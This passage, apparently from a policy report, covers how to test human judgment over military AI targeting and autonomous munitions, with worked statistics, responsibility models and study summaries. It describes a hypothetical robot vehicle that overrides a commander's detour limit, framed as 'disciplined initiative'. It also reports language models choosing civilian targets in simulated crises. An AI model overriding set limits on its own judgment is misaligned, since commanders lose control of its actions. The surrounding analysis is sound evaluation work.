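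Kahn and colleagues also tried to measure under-reliance. They reported that, in the easier rounds with an algorithm, cadets showed algorithm aversion 44.4 percent of the time and civilians 45.1 percent. They concluded that people were more likely to discount correct advice than to accept wrong advice. These figures are almost certainly too high. The advice was right in only about half of those rounds, so aversion in 44.4 percent of them would mean that cadets rejected nearly nine out of ten pieces of correct advice. Yet cadets had answered 77 percent of the practice rounds correctly, so many of them must already have had the right answer when the correct advice arrived. The researchers counted people as following advice only if they switched answers, and so appear to have classed cadets who already agreed with the algorithm as averse to it. They acknowledge that their measure can't fully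 separate distrust from other reasons for not switching.

*Beyond AI advice* avoids this problem by counting only cases in which the person's first answer differed from the AI's. A person who then switches has accepted the advice, and one who doesn't has rejected it. For studies that did not record first answers, it estimates acceptance by comparing people who received AI advice with a group who did not.

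To apply this method to the recommendation system, testers could hide the machine's label until the operator had written down an answer. This would change the operator's job, because operators normally see the label and the image together. Holbrook and colleagues suggest that making people deliberate before they see an AI's recommendation might reduce over-reliance, so the test could make operators look more careful than they are in service. Testers can check for this by giving some operators the ordinary display and comparing how many planted errors each group catches.

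A fair test of under-reliance also needs correct recommendations that look wrong at first, because almost anyone will approve a launcher in an open field. One example is a launcher under a tarpaulin, with its launch rails visible in a radar image that the operator can open. An operator who rejects the target without opening the image has dismissed good advice without checking it. But if the operator can't interpret the radar image, rejecting the target may be a reasonable response to an opaque system, even though it will be scored as a false alarm.

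### Advice with no right answer

Machines may also influence choices that testers cannot mark as right or wrong. In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 US military cadets worked for three months with an adviser in a realistic command exercise. The adviser was a robot for 41 cadets and a human for the other 21. The cadets then had to choose among five ways of dividing deaths between soldiers and civilians in an imaginary war. Sacrificing every civilian would cause 4 million deaths, compared with 6 million for sacrificing every soldier.

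After the adviser recommended minimizing total deaths, 20 of the 41 cadets advised by a robot changed their choice, as did 10 of the 21 advised by a human. The adviser then recommended protecting civilians, and 28 of the 30 cadets who had changed their choice changed it again. About half of the 30 ended with their original choice.

The robot thus had about as much influence as the human, at least over a decision on paper. But d′ has no meaning here, because neither recommendation was wrong. A cadet who changed position may have deferred to the adviser or been persuaded by a good argument. All the cadets received the same advice in the same order, so some may have changed only because someone asked them again, or returned to protecting civilians because they had preferred that from the start. Testers could separate these explanations by varying the order and giving some operators no advice.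 They would then know how much a machine can influence an operator's moral choices, but someone else would have to decide how much influence is acceptable.

### What volunteers can show about trained operators

Civilian volunteers are useful for developing tests. Researchers can recruit thousands of them to find out whether a planted error is too obvious, or whether one display leads to more mistakes than another. Experiments with volunteers can also show that a problem is possible. Holbrook and colleagues, for example, found that volunteers deferred to a worthless adviser.

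Studies of civilian volunteers can't establish how often trained operators follow wrong advice. The cadets followed it less than half as often as civilians on the same task, so civilian figures could overstate the danger. They could also understate it, because operators who have watched a system be right for months may trust it more than a volunteer who has just started using it. Operators may also be under pressure from a commander waiting for the next target, which few volunteers experience.

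Even studies of military participants leave doubt about how operators will behave in real use. Most of the West Point cadets were in their early twenties, had volunteered through a course in international relations, and spent about 12 minutes on the survey. The Israeli participants were a closer match and used a replica of a real system, but they too were making decisions in an experiment. Before relying on any of these figures, a military would need to test its own operators on the system they will use, at the pace they will use it.

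## Measuring how much the human changes the outcome

Tests with planted errors show whether operators can catch the machine's mistakes, but not how much operators change which targets the military attacks. An evaluator can estimate this by calculating how well the machine's output predicts the final decision, or by running the same cases with the machine alone, the person alone and both together.

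### The Responsibility Quantification model

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, took the first approach, using autonomous weapons as their main example. They distinguish a person's assigned duties from causal responsibility, which is what the person contributes to the outcome. An operator may have a duty to approve every strike yet contribute almost nothing to the choice of targets.

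The model measures this contribution with entropy, a measure of uncertainty. If an operator approves everything, an observer can predict the next decision with certainty, and the entropy is 0. If the operator approves half of all cases and the observer has no clue which half, predicting the next decision is like predicting a coin toss, and the entropy is 1 bit. In general:

H = −Σ p × log₂ p

where p is the probability of each possible result. The human share is then:

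Human share = H(Z | Y₁ … Yₘ, Yₐ, Yₛ) / H(Z)

Z is the action finally taken. The Y terms are the machine's sensor readings, its analysis and the action it selected. The numerator is the uncertainty about Z that remains once the observer knows the Y terms, and the denominator is the total uncertainty about Z. A share of 0 means the machine's variables completely determine the action, and a share of 1 means they give no information about it.

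Suppose a system labels 500 objects "strike" and 500 "do not strike", and the operator reverses 25 labels in each group. There are still 500 strikes, so the total uncertainty is 1 bit. Once the observer knows the label, the only uncertainty left is the 5 percent chance of a reversal:

H(Z | label) = −0.05 × log₂ 0.05 − 0.95 × log₂ 0.95 ≈ 0.29

The human share is therefore about 0.29. If the machine was wrong about 25 objects in each group and the operator reversed exactly those, every decision would be right. If the operator instead reversed 25 at random in each group, about 90.5 percent would be right. The share is 0.29 in both cases because the formula measures how much the operator changes the decisions, not whether the changes are correct.

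An operator who tosses a coin for every object gets the top score of 1. An operator who reverses every label gets 0, and so does one who studies every target and always agrees with the machine, because in both cases the label perfectly predicts the decision. The last result is intended, since Douer and Meyer set out to measure the person's *unique* contribution, but it means a low score can't show that an operator failed to think.

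In a trial reported in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024), a Wisconsin judge saw an algorithm's recommendation in a randomly chosen set of bail cases but not in the rest. Applying the formula to the published counts gives a human share of about 0.83 when the judge saw the recommendation and 0.91 when the judge did not. The second figure should be 1, because the algorithm can't have influenced decisions in cases where its recommendation was withheld. It is lower because the judge and the algorithm often reached the same answer independently. Military evaluators could likewise withhold the machine's advice in some simulated cases to estimate how much agreement would occur without its influence.

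#### What the calculation needs

The imaginary recommendation system shows operators only the targets it proposes. Its label is always "strike", so knowing the label removes no uncertainty about the outcome, and even an operator who rejects only one proposal in 1,000 gets a share of 1. To get a sensible figure, the evaluator must also count objects that the software passed over, but there is no obvious right number to include. If the evaluator counts one such object for each proposal, an operator who rejects 5 percent of proposals has a share of 0.14. If the evaluator counts 199 for each proposal, the same operator's share is 0.03.

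Opacity is less of an obstacle, since the evaluator can work from logs without knowing how the model reached its outputs. But leaving out some of the machine's variables tends to inflate the estimate of the human's share in the outcome. Suppose an operator rejects every target with a confidence score below 0.8. If the evaluator records the machine's labels but not its scores, those rejections look like the operator's contribution, even though the scores determined them.

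The formula also assumes that the system is stationary, so its behaviour and the operator's do not change over time. It further assumes that the system is ergodic, so a long enough record is representative. Learning, fatigue and software updates all violate stationarity. Douer and Meyer suggest repeating the calculation at different times to see whether the result stabilises. Evaluators could do this for each version of a periodically updated model, but a model that keeps learning may never stay the same long enough to be measured this way.

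#### Predicted, measured and perceived shares

To predict the human share before anyone has used a weapon, Douer and Meyer added the stronger assumptions that the operator is rational, knows the machine's error rates, and has evidence independent of the machine's. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) tested such predictions on 60 students, who judged whether rectangles came from a group of mostly short "intact" items or mostly long "defective" ones. A red or green light showed the machine's classification.

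Half the students did an easy version of the task, in which their sensitivity (d′) without the machine was 2.3, and half did a hard version, in which it was 1. Every student worked with both a strong system (d′ = 2.3) and a weak one (d′ = 1). They then answered questions about their own contribution, and the researchers averaged the answers into a score from 1 to 7.

| Student's task | System | Predicted share | Measured share | Perceived contribution |
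|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | Weak | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| Hard | Strong | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| Easy | Weak | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| Easy | Strong | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |

People's perceptions of their own contribution roughly followed the measured shares. Across this experiment and a second one, the correlation between perceived and measured shares was 0.94, based on six group averages. But averages don't show whether some individuals misjudged their own share badly. The students' perceptions also depended more on how good they thought the system was than on what they had contributed.

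The largest gap between prediction and behaviour arose when students with the hard task used the strong system. They intervened far more than they should have, and their combined sensitivity was 2.0, below the system's own 2.3, so they would have done better by copying the light. In the second experiment, 30 students with the hard task also used a strong system that caught nearly every defect but gave many false alarms. Their measured share was 85 percent with this system, compared with 43 percent with the ordinary strong system, but their combined sensitivity was only 1.0, compared with 2.0, so a rule that required a high human share would have favoured the system with which they performed worse.

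Douer and Meyer (2023), in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, went on to score influence and quality separately for a single decision. In their example, a system flags an object. Based on the flag alone, there is a 72 percent chance that it is right. Based on the person's own observation alone, the chance is 1 percent, and combining the two properly gives about 8 percent. The person rejects the flag and turns out to be wrong. The model attributes 79 percent of the information behind the decision to the person, but it also gives them the maximum reasonableness score of 1, because rejecting the flag had the higher expected value. The reasonableness score, too, depends on the value someone assigns to each outcome.

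### Comparing the machine, the person and both together

The second approach measures whether the person improves the results. Testers take cases with known answers and compare three arrangements. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, describe an experiment that did this for several tasks, including these two:

| Task | AI alone | Person alone | Both together |
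|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |

Comparing the last two columns shows whether the machine helps the person, and it did in both tasks. Comparing "both together" with "AI alone" shows whether the person adds anything, which is more relevant to a policy on human judgment. Adding a person raised accuracy by 17 points on birds and lowered it by 4 points on reviews. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at deciding when to trust it.

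Testers can make these comparisons with an opaque system because they need only its outputs. After an update, they must repeat the runs that involve the system, but they can keep the scores for people working alone if the task has not changed. They should not use the same small set of cases both to pick the better performer and to measure its lead, because its score on those cases may be partly luck.

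#### When the combination beats the better of the two

Vaccaro and colleagues combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They expressed each difference as Hedges' g, the gap between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.23). The combination did better than either alone when people outperformed the AI (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI outperformed people (g = −0.54).

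Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI, and found the same pattern. People and AI together again did better than people alone (g = 0.53), but in the 171 results that included the AI working alone, the combination did worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35). Results were better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, though this was only a correlation. The researchers themselves checked only small samples of the agents' work.

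The experiments may have given people too little chance to learn. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-analysed the 74 papers behind the 2024 results and found that only 10 included conditions in which participants learned the right answers as they went along. When participants had the AI's explanations but no such feedback, people working with AI did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (g = −0.31). When participants had both explanations and feedback, they tended to do better than either alone (g = 0.30), though the estimate was uncertain and no study had experimentally varied the feedback. Operators rarely get prompt, reliable feedback after real strikes, so they may need it in the simulator.

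Combining people and AI can also fail to use helpful knowledge that the people have. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) compared people and AI on 3,957 items from safety-related tasks. The AI alone was right on 65.3 percent. Groups of people working without it were right on another 12.7 percent that the AI got wrong, so a perfect rule for choosing between them would have reached 78 percent. None of the tested methods consistently achieved that gain, and people who had AI assistance corrected fewer of its errors.

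*Beyond AI advice* proposes one remedy, which is to have a person and an AI decide independently and a second person break any tie. Across 10 datasets, this was 4.45 percentage points more accurate on average than giving people the AI's advice. But when the AI wrongly disagreed with the first person, the second person rejected its answer only 47 percent of the time, whereas people who received the answer as advice rejected it 80 percent of the time. The method was still more accurate overall because the AI was usually right. A military that cares most about stopping wrong strikes might therefore prefer to give people the AI's advice, despite the lower overall accuracy, or let any disagreement block a strike.

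Published military comparisons are less complete. The U.S. Air Force's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reports that in an experiment called DASH 3, 97 percent of the best system's battle plans were viable, compared with 48 percent of the plans people made. Breaking Defense (2026) contrasted this with other recent Air Force tests, in which planning algorithms made subtle errors. The two percentages compare the best system with typical human performance, and they don't show whether officers would improve the system's plans by reviewing them.

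#### When some outcomes stay hidden

In real operations, nobody may learn what a destroyed object was. The bail trial faced a similar problem, because researchers could not see what defendants would have done if the judge had decided differently. Ben-Michael and colleagues showed that random assignment still allows a comparison.

Suppose operators receive advice on 1,000 randomly chosen objects and none on another 1,000, and observers later identify every object the operators left alone.

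| | Harmless objects left alone | Launchers left alone |
|---|---|---|
| With advice | 480 | 20 |
| Without advice | 450 | 40 |

Random assignment should give both groups about the same number of harmless objects, though nobody knows how many. Operators with advice must therefore have struck about 30 fewer harmless objects. They also missed 20 fewer launchers, so they made about 50 fewer errors. The method can't measure how many errors either group made, and it gives only a range for how the machine would have done alone. It also fails if observers lose track of the objects left alone.

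In the bail trial, the algorithm's recommendations did not significantly improve the judge's accuracy, and the algorithm alone did worse than the judge. The algorithm was a simple score based on criminal history and age, so the result provides little evidence about modern targeting software.

### A better machine leaves less to change

Douer and Meyer proved that, under their assumptions, the human share falls as the machine's sensitivity (d′) rises. In their weapon example, the share drops below 20 percent once the machine's d′ is more than double the operator's, and is close to zero once the machine's d′ is more than triple the operator's.

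An operator who improves a machine's accuracy can reduce it after the machine gets better. The careful operator in the earlier override-rate example caught 80 percent of the machine's 50 errors and raised accuracy from 95 to 98 percent. If an update cuts the errors to 10 in 1,000 recommendations, the same operator, working just as well as before, catches 8 of them but rejects about 10 correct recommendations, so accuracy falls from 99 to 98.8 percent. But if a mistaken strike is nine times as bad as a missed launcher, the operator still prevents far more harm than they cause, so testers should compare expected harm as well as accuracy.

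Such a change can happen quickly. The U.S. Department of War reports that in DASH 2, an earlier experiment in the Air Force series, one adjustment to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 percent to more than 90 percent. That would have removed at least two-thirds of the errors that people could have corrected.

One reading is that human judgment is being lost. Douer and Meyer warn that people may be kept in the loop only to satisfy a rule, where they have little effect on the outcome but take full blame when something goes wrong. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) concludes that where AI is already stronger at a decision, adding a person has repeatedly made results worse unless someone deliberately designed the collaboration. On this reading, a military that values human judgment should limit what it hands over to machines, even if its decisions become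 somewhat less accurate.

The other reading is that people now exercise their judgment when they decide whether to use the machine. A commander who studies a system's error rates and permits it in open desert but not in towns has shaped every later strike. Under the Responsibility Quantification model, that influence would count as the machine's, because the human's share is only the part of the outcome that the machine's variables don't explain. The loitering munition would score 0 whether its commander had studied the search area for two hours or picked it at random.

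A low human share is consistent with both readings. The second is convincing only if someone actually made the earlier decision and was in a position to make it well. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) argues that people need capacity, information and authority as well as the right place in the chain of causes. The second reading also fits identification better than proportionality. A machine's skill at recognizing launchers may justify trusting its labels, but it doesn't settle whether destroying a particular launcher is worth the expected civilian deaths. Unless the commander decided that in advance, the operator still has to.

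## Assessing judgment exercised before launch

The imaginary loitering munition has no contact with its commander after launch, so assessors have to examine the decision to launch it. More commanders may soon face such decisions. CSIS reports that most drones still need a continuous link to an operator and become useless if jamming cuts it, so armed forces have a strong reason to want weapons that can finish a mission alone. Russia has come closest with its V2U drone, which can reportedly find, select and attack targets without an operator, according to Just Security.

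### What the decision has to cover

Before launch, the commander has to make a decision about a situation that does not exist yet. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac, 2021) points out that the people who launch an autonomous weapon will not necessarily know exactly what it will strike, where or when. They have to rely on assumptions about what the weapon will find.

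| Part of the decision | What the commander has to decide or estimate |
|---|---|
| Area | Where the munition may search, and what else is there |
| Duration | How long it may search before it has to stop |
| Target types | What it may strike, and which harmless objects it could mistake for a target |
| Expected civilians | How many people are likely to be near a strike at that time of day |
| Rate of change | How soon the facts behind the decision could stop being true |

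These choices affect one another. After the 1991 Gulf War, the US military developed the Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System, a loitering weapon, to hunt mobile missile launchers. It could fly up to 70 miles and then search 62 square miles (about 160 square kilometres). The weapon passed its tests, but the Pentagon never fielded it. According to CNAS's *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), Pentagon leaders worried about unintended engagements, especially if the search became wider or longer.

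A commander who knows only that a munition is 99.9 percent accurate on trucks could badly underestimate the risk that it will mistake one for a launcher. Suppose an area of 160 square kilometres contains 320 farm trucks, and the munition mistakes one truck in 1,000 for a launcher. If its errors are independent and it passes over every truck without finding a real launcher, the chance of at least one mistake is 1 − 0.999³²⁰, or about 27 percent. Doubling the area and the number of trucks raises the chance to about 47 percent.

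Time creates a similar problem. In Just Security's example of the drone swarm, the brigade launches 20 minutes after aircraft spotted the tanks, which scatter before the drones arrive. At 30 kilometres an hour, a tank could travel up to 10 kilometres before the launch, so the tanks could be anywhere in a circle of about 314 square kilometres. If the flight takes another 20 minutes, that area will be four times as large when the drones arrive. It might include villages that the commander never considered.

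According to Just Security, letting the swarm hunt for individual tanks would arguably break the link with the commander's original judgment, even if the search stayed inside a set boundary. It is also unclear whether the commander would be responsible for an unlawful strike. But the commander could have anticipated that the tanks might scatter, and ordered the drones to break off if they found no formation or to search for five more minutes within two kilometres. An assessor can check whether the commander considered this possibility and chose a sensible response.

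The law sets no specific limit on how long before a strike a judgment may be made. Boulanin and colleagues, writing for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, describe a common assumption that the assessment must be made closer to the time of the strike when an area is changeable or likely to contain civilians. Some states go further and interpret the duty to take "constant care" to spare civilians as requiring supervision throughout the attack. Others reply that this could outlaw existing missiles that cannot be recalled after launch.

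### Matching intentions or foreseeing effects

The right way to measure a commander's judgment depends on what that judgment is supposed to achieve. In the 2018 US working paper, the main aim is to ensure that machines carry out the intentions of commanders and operators. CNAS, a Washington think tank, published a fuller version of this view by Robert Work, a former Deputy Secretary of Defense. Work argues that a weapon meets the standard of appropriate human judgment if its choice of target is directly tied to a deliberate human decision to carry out a lawful attack, and that nobody has to supervise the weapon after that.

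Work also says that whoever authorizes the attack must have enough information about the weapon's expected performance, the target and the surroundings, including whether civilians are present. An assessor could test for this knowledge, but Work does not say how much is enough.

The International Committee of the Red Cross and others put more weight on whether people can foresee and limit a weapon's effects. Boulanin and colleagues conclude that it would most likely be unlawful to use a weapon whose effects the user cannot sufficiently foresee. They report that the Red Cross would allow autonomous weapons to attack only objects that are military by nature. This would permit an attack on a rocket launcher but not on a school that an army was temporarily using as a headquarters.

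These views can lead to different verdicts on the same mission. A munition might, by luck, destroy exactly what its commander wanted even though nobody could have predicted that it would. Or a commander might correctly predict that one mission in 20 will hit the wrong object, and launch anyway. The effects would then be foreseeable but would not always match what the commander wanted.

Hepworth and colleagues propose replacing "meaningful human control" with "meaningful human command". They credit the term to Devitt, who suggested in 2023 that commanders write "advance control directives" setting out what a weapon may do in various situations, much as patients write instructions for their future medical care. Hepworth and colleagues base their version instead on mission command, in which commanders explain what they want and why, and leave subordinates to work out how. A machine would have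 similar freedom within the commander's intent.

The main example is an imaginary robot vehicle that carries a wounded soldier to hospital. The commander tells it to stay hidden and to ask for guidance if a detour would add more than 5 percent to the journey time. A fallen tree forces a detour that would add 7 percent, and the robot's message does not get through. The robot takes the detour anyway, and the commander approves the decision afterwards.

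The robot put the purpose of its orders ahead of one of their limits. Hepworth and colleagues present this as disciplined initiative, but it would be much more worrying in a weapon. Under Directive 3000.09, the loitering munition would have to break off at the edge of its search area, even if it had nearly found a launcher. Before testing whether a machine follows a commander's intent, assessors would need to know which parts of the order it may override.

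The proposal does not yet include a way to measure success. Hepworth and colleagues note that studies of shared understanding between people and robots mostly use questionnaires to measure the human's understanding. Nobody has defined the machine's side of that shared understanding well enough to measure it.

### Comparing the commander's intent with the results

Assessors can still compare what a commander wanted with what a weapon does. Before a trial, the commander writes down the operating limits, the results they expect and the results they would consider unintended. The munition then flies the mission with a dummy warhead or in a simulator, and assessors compare its behaviour with the record. Writing this down first prevents the commander from deciding afterwards that an unintended strike, such as one on a farm truck, was acceptable.

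The record of the commander's intent has to be specific, because almost any result would match an order to "destroy enemy vehicles in the valley". One safeguard is to show the commander 20 possible results before the trial, such as a strike on an abandoned launcher beside a clinic, and ask which ones fit their intent. A second officer can read the order and sort the same results. If the two officers often disagree, the order is probably unclear.

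Even experienced subordinates can struggle to infer what a commander wants. Shattuck and Woods (2000), in *Communication of Intent in Military Command and Control Systems*, studied US Army battalion commanders and their company commanders. The officers prepared orders as usual, and then the researchers introduced surprises that the written plan did not cover. The company commanders' responses matched what their battalion commander wanted in only 34 percent of 32 episodes. The time they had worked together, which ranged from one week to 21 months, did not seem to make a difference.

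That result suggests that assessors should compare the munition with human subordinates as well as with a perfect score, and should ask the commander how the munition ought to handle a surprise before revealing what it did.

A close match may reflect the munition more than the commander's judgment. A careless commander can get good results from a reliable weapon in an empty desert. Assessors can separate the two by giving several commanders the same munition and simulated mission. Differences in the results then come from the limits each commander set and from chance. Running each plan many times reduces the effect of chance.

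#### What 300 clean trials can show

Unintended engagements should be rare, and a short series of trials may not include any. If the true probability of one on each mission is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

Upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For large n, this is close to 3/n.

| Independent trials with no unintended engagement | 95% upper limit on the rate |
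|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

After 300 trials without an unintended engagement, testers can be fairly confident that the rate is below about 1 percent of launches. At 1 percent, 500 launches would still cause about five unintended engagements. To support a limit of one in 1,000, testers would need about 3,000 trials without one, which may be affordable only in a simulator.

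The trials also have to be independent. Suppose testers fly 30 missions at each of ten sites, and the munition's mistakes depend entirely on the site, for example because it confuses one type of grain silo with a launcher. Repeated flights at the same site then add almost no information, so the testers have in effect run ten trials, and the upper limit is about 26 percent.

The limit applies only to the version tested and to missions under the same range of conditions as the trials. If the munition is opaque, engineers can't inspect its reasoning to find out whether it would also work in snow or against a new decoy. Updates and continual learning also make it unclear when the trial results stop applying.

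The 300 trials measure the weapon's reliability, but a commander's response to them can reveal something about the commander's judgment. Assessors can give commanders the results, describe a mission in conditions that the trials did not cover, and ask them what limits they would set. A commander who treats 300 successful flights in the desert as proof that the munition is safe in a town has misunderstood the evidence.

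### Forecasting the mission

Commanders also need to predict what will happen on the mission as a whole. Someone could know exactly how often the munition mistakes a truck for a launcher but have no idea that Thursday is market day. Before launch, the commander might therefore estimate the probability that:

- the target will still be in the area when the munition arrives;
- a civilian vehicle will come within 200 metres of the target;
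- the munition will run out of time without finding anything;
- it will attack something that the commander did not intend.

Assessors can score these forecasts with the Brier score, as they would an operator's predictions of the machine's outputs. For quantities, such as the number of civilian vehicles in the area, they can ask the commander for a range that he or she is 80 percent sure contains the true number. Over many missions, about 80 percent of the ranges should contain it. Assessors should also record how wide the ranges are, because a range as wide as zero to 10,000 would almost always contain the true number.

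Each mission produces only one outcome, so a commander would need many missions to get a reliable score. In a simulator, assessors can run the commander's plan 1,000 times, varying the weather, traffic and enemy movements, and compare the commander's forecasts with how often each event occurred. If the commander expected civilians near the target on 5 percent of missions and they appeared in 30 percent of the simulated runs, the commander probably missed something. But the simulated traffic is based on someone's assumptions, which may also be wrong.

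Forecasts of very rare events are hard to score. If the true chance of an unintended engagement is 3 percent, a commander who always says 1 percent will have an average Brier score only 0.0004 worse than one who always says 3 percent. Random variation would hide that difference in any realistic number of missions. Assessors will learn more from scoring forecasts of common events that can lead to a bad strike, such as a target moving or a bus arriving.

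Commanders can still be tested this way when a munition is opaque, but forecasting well is harder because they cannot work out how it would treat an unfamiliar object. A good forecaster should express more doubt in unfamiliar conditions. Assessors can also check whether that doubt affects the plan, for example by giving commanders the same mission twice and changing only the age of the last sighting, from five minutes to two hours. A commander who sets the same limits both times should be able to explain why, though there may be no single correct search area.

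### Scoring scenarios with no single right answer

Some decisions before launch, such as whether destroying a launcher is worth three civilian deaths, have no agreed right answer. Assessors can put such cases into scenario exercises and have a panel of experienced officers and lawyers grade the commanders' decisions and reasons.

To find out whether the grades mean much, the panel members should first work separately. Simple agreement can mislead. Suppose two graders each pass 80 out of 100 decisions, and give the same grade to 80 of them. If they had handed out their grades at random, they would still have agreed on about 68. A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

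κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of cases on which the graders agree, and pₑ is the share expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. These graders agree on 80 percent of decisions, but their kappa is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.38, which is little more than a third of the possible improvement over chance.

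Experts disagree widely about proportionality. According to the Israel Democracy Institute's *Study Reveals*, researchers gave two military scenarios to 289 academic experts from 11 countries and 234 American and Israeli officers, and asked how much civilian harm would be legitimate. Israeli officers tolerated fewer civilian casualties than American officers did. *Unreliable protection* (2020), the resulting journal article, concludes that neither the academics nor the officers reached reasonable agreement.

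A commander could therefore pass or fail depending on who was on the panel. Choosing graders from one country might improve agreement, but they could be agreeing only because they share the same assumptions. *In Bello Proportionality*, a philosophical follow-up, argues that the disagreement casts serious doubt on whether experts can give practical guidance at all.

That conclusion may be too pessimistic for an exercise that does not need an exact number. A panel could fail only the decisions that every member considers indefensible and record the range of opinion on the rest. It could also ask members to estimate the likely casualties before grading each decision, which would show whether they disagree about the facts or about what the facts justify.

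Graders can also look at how the commander reached the decision. Amichai Cohen of the Israel Democracy Institute recommends focusing on the process before an attack and the investigation afterwards, because there is little agreement on numbers. Graders might ask whether the commander requested a fresh image of the area, considered a smaller warhead or noticed that the intelligence was six hours old. Graders will probably agree more often on these questions than on proportionality. However, a commander can learn to ask the right questions and ignore the answers, so the grades should also cover how the answers affected the plan.

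In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) separates clear legal violations from decisions about how much harm to accept. Drinkall ran 90 simulated crises with three language models, since superseded, and counted how often they chose civilian targets. Drinkall also measured the simulated civilian casualties attached to the strikes they chose, and the average rose from 16.5 early in a crisis to 27.7 later. Assessors could use similar measures with commanders, failing those who choose plainly unlawful targets and reporting the casualty figures without a pass mark. A long exercise would also show whether commanders accept more harm as a crisis continues.

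#### In the Moment

When DARPA (2022) announced its In the Moment program, it explained that ordinary ways of evaluating AI require people to agree on the right outcome. For decisions with no agreed right answer, the program instead measured how closely an algorithm's choices resembled those of a particular trusted person. *DARPA's In the Moment (ITM) Program* (Turek, 2024) describes a plan to turn this resemblance into an alignment score and test whether it affected people's willingness to delegate decisions to the algorithm.

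The early work concerned medical triage, in which medics decide whom to treat first. The researchers measured preferences, such as how much a medic favoured patients from their own unit or those who were less to blame for the situation, and adjusted an AI to share them. *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, by McVay, de Visser and colleagues, reports results from 64 military medical personnel. Given a choice between an AI adjusted to decide as they would and an unadjusted one, participants chose the adjusted AI 85 percent of the time. Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action*, an account by one of the developers, gives 85 percent as the target for the program's second phase, up from 60 percent.

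The link between alignment and trust was much weaker. The correlation was about 0.22, so alignment accounted for only about 5 percent of the variation in trust ratings. McVay and colleagues also found that the measured preferences predicted what people did in a more realistic virtual-reality exercise. This is useful evidence that answers to written scenarios can help predict behaviour, though the participants were treating casualties, not planning attacks.

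A decision can match someone's preferences and still be wrong. *ALIGN* (2025), which describes software for adjusting AI in this way, gives the example of a thief and a person who tried to stop the theft. The thief has worse injuries, and the unadjusted AI treats the thief first. When told to give great weight to moral merit, the AI treats the other person first. This change aligns it more closely with a certain kind of decision-maker, but many doctors would say it makes the AI worse at triage.

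The same method could compare a trainee commander's launch decisions with those of respected commanders. A large difference would be a good reason to ask the trainee for an explanation. But someone would have to choose the respected commanders, and a trainee who disagreed with them might be right.

An alignment score could also help a commander decide how much to leave to a machine. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) finds that a person should be willing to delegate every possible decision to a machine only if their values are almost perfectly aligned. A commander who sends a munition to one valley for 30 minutes delegates far less. Tight operating limits can therefore make up for some differences between what the commander and the machine would choose, provided the commander knows where those differences matter.

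### Whether a good outcome shows good judgment

According to *The Conduct of Hostilities, Attack Effects, and Criminal Accountability* (Corn, 2024), the law judges commanders by whether the decision to attack was reasonable given the information reasonably available at the time. This is much harder than judging them by what happened after launch. A commander who knowingly launches an attack expected to cause clearly excessive civilian harm can be guilty of a war crime even if everyone survives, while one who reasonably expected little harm may have acted lawfully even if many people die. Corn accepts that results can be evidence about the decision, but thinks they should rarely be conclusive.

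People find it hard to ignore outcomes when they judge decisions. In *Outcome Bias and Expertise*, Broude and Levy (2019) tested this with hypothetical military decisions, one of them based on a 2009 air strike on two stolen fuel trucks near Kunduz, Afghanistan, which killed up to 142 people, most of them civilians. Furze (2019) reports in *How do you judge tough military decisions?* that all participants received the same facts about a decision, but some learned that civilians had died and others that none had. Every group of participants was more likely to call the attack unlawful when told that civilians had died. Israeli students with field combat experience showed the least bias, and Australian officers also showed relatively little.

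Expert panels should grade a launch decision before they learn how the mission ended, because knowing the outcome can bias their grades. Choosing graders with field experience may also help, but it would not remove this bias.

Outcomes still provide some evidence. Suppose 98 percent of careful commanders' missions and 90 percent of careless commanders' missions end without civilian harm, and an assessor initially thinks a commander is equally likely to be either. After one harmless mission, the probability that the commander is careful rises only to 52 percent. After ten in a row, it reaches 70 percent. If the first mission instead causes civilian harm, the probability that the commander is careless rises to 83 percent. Assessors therefore have much more reason to examine a decision closely after a bad outcome than to approve of it after a good one.

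Even a long run of good outcomes can mislead if commanders face different risks. A commander who sends munitions only over open desert may have a perfect record, while a better one who has to find launchers near towns may not. Comparing them fairly would require knowing what each could have foreseen before every launch, including those that ended well.

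## Re-testing when the system is updated or keeps learning

A judgment score describes particular people working with a particular version of a system. If the operators of the imaginary recommendation system catch 90 percent of planted errors, that rate depends on which mistakes version 4 makes and on where the operators have learned to expect them. A new version may make different mistakes, or make them where the operators haven't learned to look. An equally skilled new crew may also score differently because it has never seen version 4 mistake a grain trailer for a launcher.

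Before launch, a commander may set limits for a loitering munition based on one version's error rates. Those limits may be sensible for that version but too loose after an update.

### How a better machine can lead to worse decisions

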